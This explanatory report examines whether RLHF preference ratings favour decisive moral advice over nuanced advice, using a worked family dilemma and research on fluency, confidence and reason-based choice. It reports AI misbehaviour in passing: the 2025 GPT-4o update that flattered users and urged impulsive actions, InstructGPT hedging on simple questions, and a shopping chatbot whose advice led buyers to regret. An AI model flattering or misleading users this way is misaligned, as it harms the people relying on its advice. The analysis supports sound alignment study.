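# Do human preference ratings reward decisive, simple moral advice over nuanced advice?

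## What is being asked, and how ratings train an assistant

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language, including personal ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left 639,000. In roughly 6 per cent of these, people wanted to know what to do in their own lives, and 12 per cent of those conversations concerned relationships.

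Companies that build assistants train them partly on preference ratings, which are people's judgements of which of two or more replies is better. A rater may be a paid worker or a user clicking a button. The question is whether these ratings favour decisive moral advice over nuanced advice. Decisive advice states clearly what the asker, the person with the problem, should do. Nuanced advice sets out competing considerations or conditions, and may or may not end in a recommendation.

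The strongest form of the hypothesis is that human ratings train an assistant to give simpler and more confident moral advice than the raters themselves would endorse on reflection. On this account, a rater can grasp a clear verdict at once and defend choosing it in a sentence. Reasons for compromise are harder to put into words because they depend on history, tone, and what the other person might do next. A rater may sense that these reasons matter without being able to explain why, and so chooses the clear verdict. Training on such choices then teaches the assistant to give similar advice.

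*The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on why language models assert things they do not know, argues that raters reward fluency and confidence and penalise restraint. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, and it concerns factual answers more than moral ones. By contrast, *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that users preferred well-reasoned and nuanced replies.

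### From a rater's choice to an assistant's habits

A language model starts out predicting the next word of a text. Lambert's *Lecture 1* calls the product of this stage "a glorified autocomplete model", which continues a sentence but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Developers next train it on examples of good answers. They then usually use ratings, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because nobody can write down a formula for good advice, but most people can say which of two pieces of advice is better, even when they could not have written either.

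*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work followed. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who read requests, often sent by customers, and ranked four to nine candidate replies to each. Each ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser, so four replies give six pairs and nine give 36.

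The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second program that reads a request and a reply and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a rater would pick the higher-scoring reply. The reward model can then score replies that no human has seen. In the last stage, the assistant writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from the starting model.

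Much of a rater's judgement is lost when ratings are turned into training data. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales on which people can mark one reply as slightly or much better than another. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or a loss before training. The winning reply only has to be better than the other one shown, so both may be poor. Disagreement between raters can also be lost. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models trained on majority votes predict a clear winner even where raters split. A single number also has to cover every quality being judged. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among these qualities.

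Ratings also leave out most of the rater's reasons. If a rater picks a reply because it is wise, and the reply is also short, the reward model receives only the result, and shortness may predict the next winner as well as wisdom does. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause people's choices. They add that ratings can teach only features on which the paired replies differ. For example, if both replies in every pair give firm verdicts, the ratings can't show whether people like firm verdicts, however many are collected.

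The instructions given to raters matter too. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge, and the finished model hedged on simple questions. For example, it said nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, when in fact the pumpkin very likely explodes. The team suspected that raters had favoured hedged replies and that the reward model had learned this preference. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, ratings can also make an assistant less decisive.

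It also matters who rates the replies. The InstructGPT contractors rated replies to other people's requests, knew little about the circumstances behind them, and agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Users who rate replies to their own questions know the circumstances but have a stake in the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional training signal. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the asker when correction or qualification is called for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes combined to cause the problem, and that user feedback likely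 amplified it because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Lambert's textbook treats it as an open question whether the person who writes a request should also rate the replies.

Much of the feedback used to train assistants now comes from AI models rather than people, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest assistants is not public. Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs. To improve relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. Human preferences could still influence such a procedure, but less directly, for instance through the grader's own earlier training.

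### One dilemma, four replies

A woman asks an assistant whether she should stop speaking to her brother, who missed their father's seventieth birthday. It is fairly clear from her message that she has half decided to cut him off. Here are four replies she might get.

| Name | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off | Stop speaking to him. He knew what the day meant and chose not to come. | 15 |
| Call | Call him this week. One missed birthday is not a reason to lose a brother. | 15 |
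| Weigh, then call | You have every reason to be angry, and so has your father. But you don't know why he stayed away, and silence won't tell you. Call him and ask before deciding anything. | 32 |
| Weigh only | Distance might spare you another disappointment. It might also cost you a brother over one bad day. Much may depend on how he has treated you in all the years before this. | 32 |

A vote between Cut off and Weigh only would not be enough to test the hypothesis, because the two replies differ in nearly every way. Cut off gives a verdict, sounds certain, is half as long and rests on one simple idea. It also favours leaving over repair and agrees with the asker. If 80 out of 100 raters chose it, we could not tell from the count alone which of these features were the reason.

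Other pairs of replies differ in fewer ways. *Cut off* and *Call* are equally long, blunt and decisive, so a choice between them depends on direction (leave or repair) and on agreement with the woman, and can't show whether the rater prefers decisive advice. *Call* and *Weigh, then call* recommend the same direction, so a rater choosing between them is deciding whether the extra reasons are worth 17 extra words. *Weigh, then call* and *Weigh only* are the same length, and both consider more than one side. They differ in the recommendation and in tone, because *Weigh only* is full of hedges, words such as "might" and "may" that mark uncertainty.

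Even tone and verdict can vary independently. "I would probably call him" gives a hedged verdict, while "There is no right answer here" sounds confident but gives no verdict.

The reply "Call" is very decisive, and it advises repairing the relationship. Proof that raters prefer decisive advice would therefore not prove that they favour breaking family ties over repairing them. That conclusion would require decisive advice to leave to be rated above decisive advice to repair, or at least to appear more often among the replies raters compare. "Weigh, then call" gives nuanced advice that ends in a clear instruction, so a rater who wants to know what to do can have that without giving up the reasons.

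Ratings may also reward agreement. An angry asker may rate Cut off highly because it sides with her, and her rating would look the same as a preference for harsh verdicts. If she had written that she missed her brother terribly, Call would have been the flattering reply. Anthropic's report warns about confident verdicts on one-sided accounts, such as agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. The brother's side is also missing here, and Cut off asserts that he "chose not to come" when the woman has said only that he wasn't there.

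Raters often favour longer replies, so a nuanced reply may win because it is longer, even if raters are indifferent to its nuance or dislike it. This can hide a preference for simple advice. Researchers use length control, a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of one reply being longer than the other. Movva and colleagues hold the difference in word count fixed and check whether a given feature still predicts the rater's choice. This method can show that a feature is associated with the choice, but not that it causes it.

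An evasive reply is different from a nuanced one. Weigh only gives the woman something to think about, namely how her brother has behaved over the years. The reply "Family relationships are complex, and only you can decide" also gives no verdict, but it contains nothing that could guide her, and a rater who marks it down may be objecting to its lack of content. Even one person can find it hard to tell evasion from nuance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on a 100-point scale on one occasion and 54 on another. They suggest that the reply could seem balanced or non-committal, depending on which way of looking at it came to mind.

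### When a preference is a bias

Clear advice can be better advice. A woman who is upset and has been thinking about a problem for a week may be helped more by "Call him this week" than by three considerations she has already thought of. A rater who prefers the direct reply for that reason is being reasonable. The preference becomes a bias when raters choose a reply for a feature that does not make the advice better, judged either by the raters themselves later or by the advice's results.

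*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to check this, using shopping advice. In the experiment, 200 people consulted a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and everyone rated the service again. A chatbot trained to produce immediate satisfaction averaged 3.74 at first and 2.65 afterwards, with a regret rate of 64 per cent. Another, trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome, averaged 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23 per cent. The two chatbots' initial ratings were almost the same. People gave the ratings in the experiment, but an AI model stood in for human raters during training, so the results do not establish what the chatbots would have learned from real people's feedback.

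People can prefer explanations that contain misleading cues, even when they never change their minds about them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on 18,891 preference ratings of explanations meant to help readers tell human writing from AI writing. Participants preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's in 62.2 per cent of trials. Yet the trained model's explanations often included cues suggesting a human author when an AI had written the text.

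Moral advice is harder to check than either of these. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but the woman who cuts off her brother never finds out how the phone call would have gone. It is easier to ask her later what she thinks of the advice, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a similar plan, to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily after relying too much on short-term feedback. But her later judgement can mislead too, because a year of not speaking to her brother may itself persuade her that she was right to cut him off.

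A rating may also express no settled view, in which case it is neither a reasonable preference nor a bias. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater scored an identical reply more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57 per cent of these cases and formed one on the spot in a further 32 per cent. The cases were selected for being inconsistent, so these percentages don't apply to ratings in general. Still, most of the cases in which raters formed a preference on the spot involved value-laden content, and the brother dilemma is also value-laden.

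Calling a leaning among raters a bias also assumes a view of the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, which is how OpenAI described the InstructGPT work. They may provide evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic's early work here, because raters interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Or they may hold authority, somewhat as a small legislature does. If they do, it is hard to call their preference for verdicts a mistake, because they are entitled to decide what the assistant should do. However, Coyne ties that authority to a random or representative choice of raters, and Ouyang and colleagues write that their 40 contractors clearly did not represent the people who would use the model.

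## How easy reading and a confident tone affect judgements of advice

A rater who prefers "Stop speaking to him" to a reply that weighs both sides may be responding to how easy the advice is to read or how confident it sounds. Psychologists have studied both influences for decades, but mostly with trivia, sayings, essays and forecasts, and only occasionally with moral questions.

### How ease turns into approval

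Fluency is how easy a text feels to read and take in. Schwarz et al. (2021), who reviewed several decades of experiments, describe how it affects judgement. Dark print, familiar words or a coherent argument can make a text easy to process, and readers find this ease mildly pleasant. In an experiment by Winkielman and Cacioppo, for example, people's smiling muscles became more active when a preceding cue made a blurred drawing easier to recognise. Readers then use the feeling to answer whatever question is at hand. If asked whether a name is famous, they take ease as a sign that they have come across it before, and if asked whether a statement is true, they take ease as a sign that it is.

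Inferences from how easy a text is to read are often sound, because familiar things are easier to read. But people notice the feeling of ease or difficulty more readily than its cause. If poor light makes a text hard to follow, for example, a reader may conclude that the argument is muddled. Readers rely on the feeling much less when they notice that its cause is irrelevant.

In one experiment covered by the review, Song and Schwarz gave people something close to practical advice, a recipe or an exercise routine, in an easy or a difficult font. Those who read the easy font expected the activity to be quicker and more pleasant, and they were more willing to try it. A reply that is easy to read might likewise make its recommendation seem easier to carry out, whether it recommends phoning a brother or cutting off contact with him.

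Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read (red and blue), others in fainter ones (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so ease of reading must have shifted some of the answers.

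Rhyme can also make a saying seem more accurate. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings about human behaviour and replaced one rhyming word in each with a synonym, so that "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each read ten sayings in the rhyming form and twenty in an altered form, and rated how accurately each described people. On a nine-point scale, the rhyming sayings averaged 6.38, and the two sets of altered sayings averaged 5.15 and 5.33. Yet when the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate, all 60 students said no. Their preference for rhyme counts as a bias because they themselves considered rhyme irrelevant to accuracy. In the follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), cautioning participants weakened the advantage of rhyme.

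Fluency may not explain this result. The students found both forms equally easy to understand, and McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest instead that people treat a pleasing form as a sign of truth. They also left out value judgements, because people might hesitate to call them accurate or inaccurate, so the result may not apply to advice about a brother, which is largely a value judgement.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whole passages rather than single sentences. In the first of five experiments, 71 Stanford undergraduates each read an excerpt from a graduate school application and decided whether to admit the writer. Some read the original, while others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. He combined each reader's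 decision and confidence into a score from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission). The original averaged 0.67, the version with a third of those words replaced averaged −0.17, and the version with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

In another experiment, Oppenheimer simplified a sociology abstract instead, because clumsy synonyms might have made the essays worse. Readers rated the intelligence of the simplified abstract's author at 4.80 out of 7, against 4.26 for the original. A hard-to-read font also lowered the rating, from 4.50 to 4.04. But when he printed an essay on a printer low on toner, readers of the faint copy rated the author higher, at 5.0, than readers of the normal copy did, at 4.0. Oppenheimer argues that readers could see why the faint copy was hard to read and overcorrected for it.

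The toner experiment had only 27 participants. Oppenheimer reports the main result of the first experiment as significant at the 5 per cent level, but the test statistic he gives corresponds to a probability of about 9 per cent. The experiment with the simplified abstract is better evidence, because it shows that plain words can help even when the author didn't choose them.

### Which findings held up

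Legibility had a small effect on judgements of truth in the original experiment. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) puts it at 0.13 standard deviations. Other experiments with colour contrast have produced figures from 0.51 to 1.65, so the true size is unclear. People can also learn to associate easy reading with falsehood. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants practised on easy questions in which the false statements always appeared in the clearer colours. Afterwards, on questions they could not answer from knowledge, they tended to believe the fainter statements.

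The effect of repetition has better support. People judge a statement truer when they have encountered it before, and a meta-analysis of 70 studies puts this effect at 0.49 standard deviations. Silva and colleagues found that this effect is also harder to train people out of. According to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, researchers have found it with opinions and moral judgements as well as trivia. Stock moral advice may therefore seem true to a rater partly because it is familiar. That wouldn't always favour harsh verdicts, since stock phrases include both "you deserve better" and "blood is thicker than water".

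Some fluency effects depend on the materials used. Song and Schwarz found that people thought invented food additives more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. Schwarz et al. report that Bahník and Vranka got the same result with the original names but not with new ones.

The better-known claim that hard-to-read text makes people think harder has failed to replicate. An early experiment with 40 people seemed to support it. Participants solved more trick mathematics problems, where the obvious answer is wrong, when the problems appeared in a hard-to-read font. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016) gives the average scores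 for more than 7,000 people as 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one. The hard font slowed people down slightly. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, whatever people's skill with numbers. There is therefore little reason to expect raters to reflect more on a reply because it is harder to read.

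Few experiments have tested how fluency affects moral judgement, and their results are mixed. In *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) had participants read six short descriptions of wrongdoing, including a man punching another in a bar and a family eating its dead dog. Some descriptions were in a font that was easy to read and others in one that was difficult. Participants judged an act less wrong when its description was unexpectedly easy to read after the ones before it.

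This result does not clearly support the idea that fluency favours harsh verdicts. Participants were more lenient towards the wrongdoer when the description was easy to read, so an easily read account of the missed birthday might make the brother look less guilty. Laham and colleagues also varied the description of the act, whereas a rater judges someone else's advice about it. In *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, a hard-to-read font shifted people's choices towards the option with the greatest total benefit. The font changed which answer people gave, but we can't tell from this whether they would have preferred a firm answer to a balanced one.

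### Confident advisers and their mistakes

The research on confidence more closely resembles choosing between two pieces of advice. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and made more extreme judgements. If an adviser is perfectly calibrated, 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely happen. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the second and third showed that the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

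Confidence can count against an adviser once a mistake comes to light. In the second of two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one with some uncertainty. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it hurt the confident witness more because only that witness had been sure about the wrong detail.

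MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from similar experiments that people rely on confidence when they have no other information, because they assume that confident people are more often right. When people have evidence of calibration, meaning how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy, they use that instead. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults do this but children of five and six do not, which suggests that it takes some skill. It probably takes effort too. One plain mistake by a witness is easy to remember, but judging a stock adviser means comparing a series of stated likelihoods with what happened.

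Moral advice can seldom be shown to be plainly wrong, because the person who follows it never sees how the other choice would have gone. People may also disagree about what a good outcome would be. One friend may care most that the person has peace, and another that the family stays together. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but in most of life feedback is patchy, late and biased. Police officers, for instance, grow more confident with experience that they can detect lies.

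Raters are usually less able than the asker to find out how confident advice turned out. They rate a reply soon after reading it, before anyone could have acted on it, and a paid annotator may never learn what the asker did. If raters don't know which model wrote each reply, they also can't track how often each model's confident advice turns out well.

Moral advice sometimes includes factual claims that can turn out to be false. "Cut off", the blunt verdict among the four replies to the woman, includes the claim that her brother "chose not to come". Suppose she learns the next day that he was in hospital. The witness experiments suggest that a confident reply would then lose more credibility than a hedged one, and that she might also trust the rest of its advice less. Her rating would not reflect this because she gave it before she found out.

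### Uncertain advice from a confident adviser

Price and Stone's students could have been responding to the adviser's manner, the advice itself, or both. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tried to separate the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* Across 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, and made their own prediction. They rated the advice in nine of the studies and chose between advisers in the other two.

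Some advisers expressed doubt about themselves, such as by saying "I am not sure but". Participants rated these advisers clearly lower, as earlier research would predict. Other advisers expressed no self-doubt but gave a range of possible results, stated a probability, or said that one result was more likely than another. Participants did not rate this uncertain advice lower, and sometimes they rated it above advice that was certain. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary from the University of Chicago's Booth business school, mentions one exception, which is that participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

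The table applies these distinctions to the woman and her brother. The findings in the last column come from forecasts and may not hold for family advice.

| Where the uncertainty lies | How it might sound in advice about the brother | What happened with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| In the adviser | "I'm not sure, but I'd call him." | Lower ratings |
| In the advice, as a comparison | "A call is more likely to help than silence." | No penalty, and often an advantage in direct choices |
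| In a "probably" from a confident adviser | "Call him. It will probably help." | Lower ratings |

Later studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023) support the same conclusion. They gave people numerical forecasts, some with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true figure with a stated probability. People then chose between the adviser's forecast and their own. In all but one of the studies, they were more inclined to choose the adviser's when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Expressing uncertainty may even have made the advice more persuasive.

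Readers also differ in how they judge confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seems highly certain. Advisers also seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, presumably because this suggests they can tell easy cases from hard ones. An assistant that is equally firm about a missed birthday and a violent partner would lack that variation, but a rater who sees only one reply at a time couldn't notice.

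Wording can affect credibility even when an adviser expresses complete certainty. As its title indicates, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) compares personal and impersonal statements of certainty, and people find the impersonal form more credible. This fits the view that readers distinguish a speaker's certainty from the certainty of the claim.

These studies all concern facts or forecasts. People know that a football match could go either way, so an adviser who gives a 60 per cent chance sounds well informed. Doubt about right and wrong may come across differently. A rater who thinks people obviously owe their families a second chance could take an adviser's hesitation as a sign of weak principles, while another rater could take it as a sign of care.

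There seem to be few experiments on advisers who express moral doubt, but there is related work on people who make moral decisions for themselves. Observers praise people more for good decisions, and condemn them more for bad ones, when the decisions are made quickly rather than slowly. They take speed as a sign that the person was certain and therefore had unmixed motives.

If people judge advisers in a similar way, a firm tone would strengthen whatever a rater already thinks of the verdict. Raters who agree that the woman should cut her brother off would admire a firm reply more than a hesitant one, and those who disagree would dislike it more. Whether firm verdicts have an overall advantage would then depend on how many raters agree with them. But giving advice is different from acting on one's own decision, and openly describing a decision as difficult is different from making it slowly.

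### What carries over to a rater

Raters compare two replies, which probably makes fluency matter more. Schwarz et al. report that fluency has a stronger influence when it varies from one item to the next than when each person sees only easy or only difficult material. A 15-word reply may seem especially clear next to a 32-word one.

A rater might notice that one reply is merely easier to read and correct for that, as Oppenheimer's readers did with the faint print. Correcting for it is harder when the reply is easier to read because the advice itself is simpler. A reply with one consideration is easier to understand than a reply with three, and the rater has no obvious reason to ignore that. Sometimes it should count, because the asker also has to understand the advice.

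The influence of fluency also depends on who is rating. According to Schwarz et al., people rely more on content and less on ease when a topic matters to them personally or when they want to be accurate, and more on ease when they are distracted. Noah and colleagues repeated several fluency experiments and found the usual effects when participants answered in private, but weaker ones when they felt observed. A user who rates advice about her own brother cares about the subject but rates it in private. A paid annotator has no personal stake and may be working through many pairs of responses, but may also expect someone to check the ratings. It is therefore hard to predict which of them fluency would influence more.

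The preference for a confident manner probably carries over more directly to moral advice, because raters usually lack the evidence that would correct it. They would probably prefer "Call him this week" to "I'm not sure, but you could call him", although only preference datasets can show how raters treat hedges in AI replies. A reply can also be confident about what the woman doesn't know, as in "You don't know why he stayed away", and the forecasting studies give no reason to expect raters to penalize it as they might a hedge.

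Concluding that raters prefer advice with fewer considerations is a much larger step. Reber and Schwarz changed the colour of a statement, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh changed a rhyme, and Oppenheimer changed vocabulary or print, all while keeping the meaning the same or nearly so, whereas nuanced advice differs in meaning from a bare verdict. Oppenheimer also limited his conclusion to needless complexity and allowed that readers may approve of a long word when it is the best one for the purpose. They could likewise approve of a second or third consideration when it suits the advice.

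"Weigh, then call" acknowledges the woman's anger before telling her to phone. It uses short, familiar words and ends with a clear instruction, so these experiments give no reason to expect raters to prefer the bare "Call him this week". "Weigh only" is more likely to lose, because it hedges in every sentence and never recommends anything. Raters who reject it may be reacting to "might" and "may", and might accept the same considerations if they were stated more confidently.

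## Why reasons for compromise can be harder to state

Advice to repair a relationship might lose votes even when it is plain and confident, because the reasons for it may be harder to put into words. The woman can say in one sentence that she is angry at her brother because he missed the birthday. Her reasons for phoning him might not be single events like that one. They might include a shared childhood, the times she has let him down herself, and the help each may need from the other when their father is old.

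This argument assumes that reasons for repair are harder to state than reasons for leaving, and that people rely too heavily on the reasons they can state. Psychologists have tested the second assumption directly, though mostly with consumer goods.

### Asking people to analyse their reasons

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In another study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every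 attribute made the courses seem more alike.

Someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has not obviously made a mistake, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether people later regretted their choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter told them they would not have to hand in their answers. The other group wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home, with nobody watching her choose.

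Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 95 per cent took one of the paintings, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. About three and a half weeks later, the researchers phoned the women to ask questions such as whether they had hung the poster and how much they liked it. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.26 for the others.

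Their written answers suggest why. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although women in the other group almost never chose those posters. The figures for the paintings were closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. The women's later ratings closely followed the attitude their reasons implied, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the appeal of the humorous posters was easy to put into words, unlike that of the paintings. The women temporarily adopted the view their reasons supported, but their usual taste returned once the poster was on the wall.

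One result fits this explanation less well. Women who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting were less happy with it on average (−0.10) than women who chose a painting without analysing their reasons (0.23), when the two groups should have been equally happy. The groups had only 14 and 19 members, so the gap may be due to chance. If it isn't, choosing the wrong poster can't fully explain the regret.

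Analysing reasons seemed to matter most to women who had taken few art courses. Those who analysed their reasons rated the humorous posters 6.08 out of 9, compared with 3.63 for those who did not. Among women who had taken more art courses, the ratings were 4.97 and 4.17, but the difference between the two levels of experience was not statistically reliable. A paid annotator reading about a stranger's family may be in a similar position to the women who knew little about art, because the annotator has few settled views about the family to compete with the stated reasons.

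Wilson and others also studied dating couples, which brings the research closer to family advice. In a 1984 experiment, some people analysed why their relationship was going the way it was. Their statements about the relationship afterwards were a poor guide to whether the couple stayed together. Wilson and Kraft (1993) asked people to analyse their reasons on four occasions, and participants' attitudes changed about as much as if they had done so once. Wilson and colleagues explain that attitudes shift towards whatever the reasons imply, so someone who happens to think of a partner's good qualities could become more committed.

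The jam and poster experiments were both small, and there seem to be no direct replications of either. Psychologists also disagree about the idea behind them. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* describes a split over whether people know what drives their choices or make up plausible explanations afterwards.

Even if the effect is real, it is a problem for the claim about ratings. Easily stated reasons misled the women who had to write their reasons down. The women who wrote about something else chose the paintings and were happier with their choices. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button usually doesn't have to explain her choice, so her rating should reflect both the reasons she can put into words and those she can't. The argument works only if raters look for reasons without being asked.

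### Choosing the option with the best reasons

According to the theory of reason-based choice, which Shafir, Simonson and Tversky set out in a 1993 review, people who are unsure which option they want choose the one they can find the best reasons for.

The best-known example comes from an experiment Shafir published the same year. He asked 170 people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked which parent should get custody, 64 per cent chose Parent B, and when asked which should be denied it, 55 per cent also chose Parent B.

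Denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other, so the two percentages for Parent B should add up to 100, but they add up to 119. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, explain that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and Parent B had more of both.

Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave the custody problem and seven others from Shafir's paper to 1,026 people online. The percentages for Parent B added up to 101.8, close to the 100 expected if the wording of the question made no difference. Of the eight problems, two produced results like the originals, two went the other way and four showed no effect. Many Labs 2, a project that gave the custody problem to thousands of people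 in several countries, found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts.

Shafir and Cheek reply that the descriptions no longer mean what they did in 1993. People in their surveys saw average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child as clear advantages, though both had once seemed neutral. When Shafir and Cheek rewrote the descriptions of the two parents to restore the original contrast, the percentages for Parent B added up to 128 in one study and 119 in another, each with more than 550 participants. So the pattern seems real but sensitive to wording, and it may not appear with the replies an assistant writes.

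Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for a different explanation, that people feel more need to justify choosing an option than rejecting one, so differences between the options matter more when they choose. Shafir and Cheek accept that this may play a part.

Raters are usually asked to choose the better reply, not reject the worse one. If Shafir is right, they will give extra weight to strengths, so a reply with one obvious strength could win despite an equally obvious weakness. "Cut off" might be such a reply, because it is clear but harsh. Raters asked to choose the better reply would then choose it more often than raters asked to reject the worse one would keep it.

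The custody problem also casts doubt on the idea that shared history is hard to express. "Very close relationship with the child" sums up years of family life in six words, and it was one of Parent B's main attractions. But Shafir supplied those words, so the participants didn't have to find them. An assistant's reply could also put shared history into words for a rater, by briefly reminding the woman what she and her brother have meant to each other, but the assistant would need to know something about their past.

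### When the middle option is easier to defend

Compromise can also be easier to defend. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 students to choose between products that were better in one respect and worse in another. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair. When both alternatives had more functions but were more likely to need repair, 26 per cent of students chose it. When one alternative was simpler and more reliable and the other more elaborate and less reliable, 48 per cent did. The gain from being the middle option, known as the compromise effect, averaged about 17.5 percentage points across five kinds of product.

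Simonson expected the middle option to attract students more strongly if they were warned that classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. It did in a pilot study with 147 students. In the larger study, the difference was 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant, perhaps because students at two of the three universities took the warning less seriously. The predicted difference appeared at Simonson's own university. These experiments therefore provide good evidence that the middle option is attractive, but mixed evidence that having to justify a choice makes it more so.

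In a further study, Simonson asked 100 students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. The students thought a middle option was less likely to attract criticism, but no easier to justify. When asked whom they would be more likely to criticise, 65 picked a student who tends to avoid middle options and 35 picked one who tends to choose them. Some described the student who chooses middle options as "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity". A rater might say something similar about "Weigh only".

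Simonson also recorded students thinking aloud as they chose. Those who picked a middle option tended to deliberate longer and consider both its advantages and disadvantages. Most had no difficulty giving a reason for their decision, which was that the option was a compromise or the middle choice.

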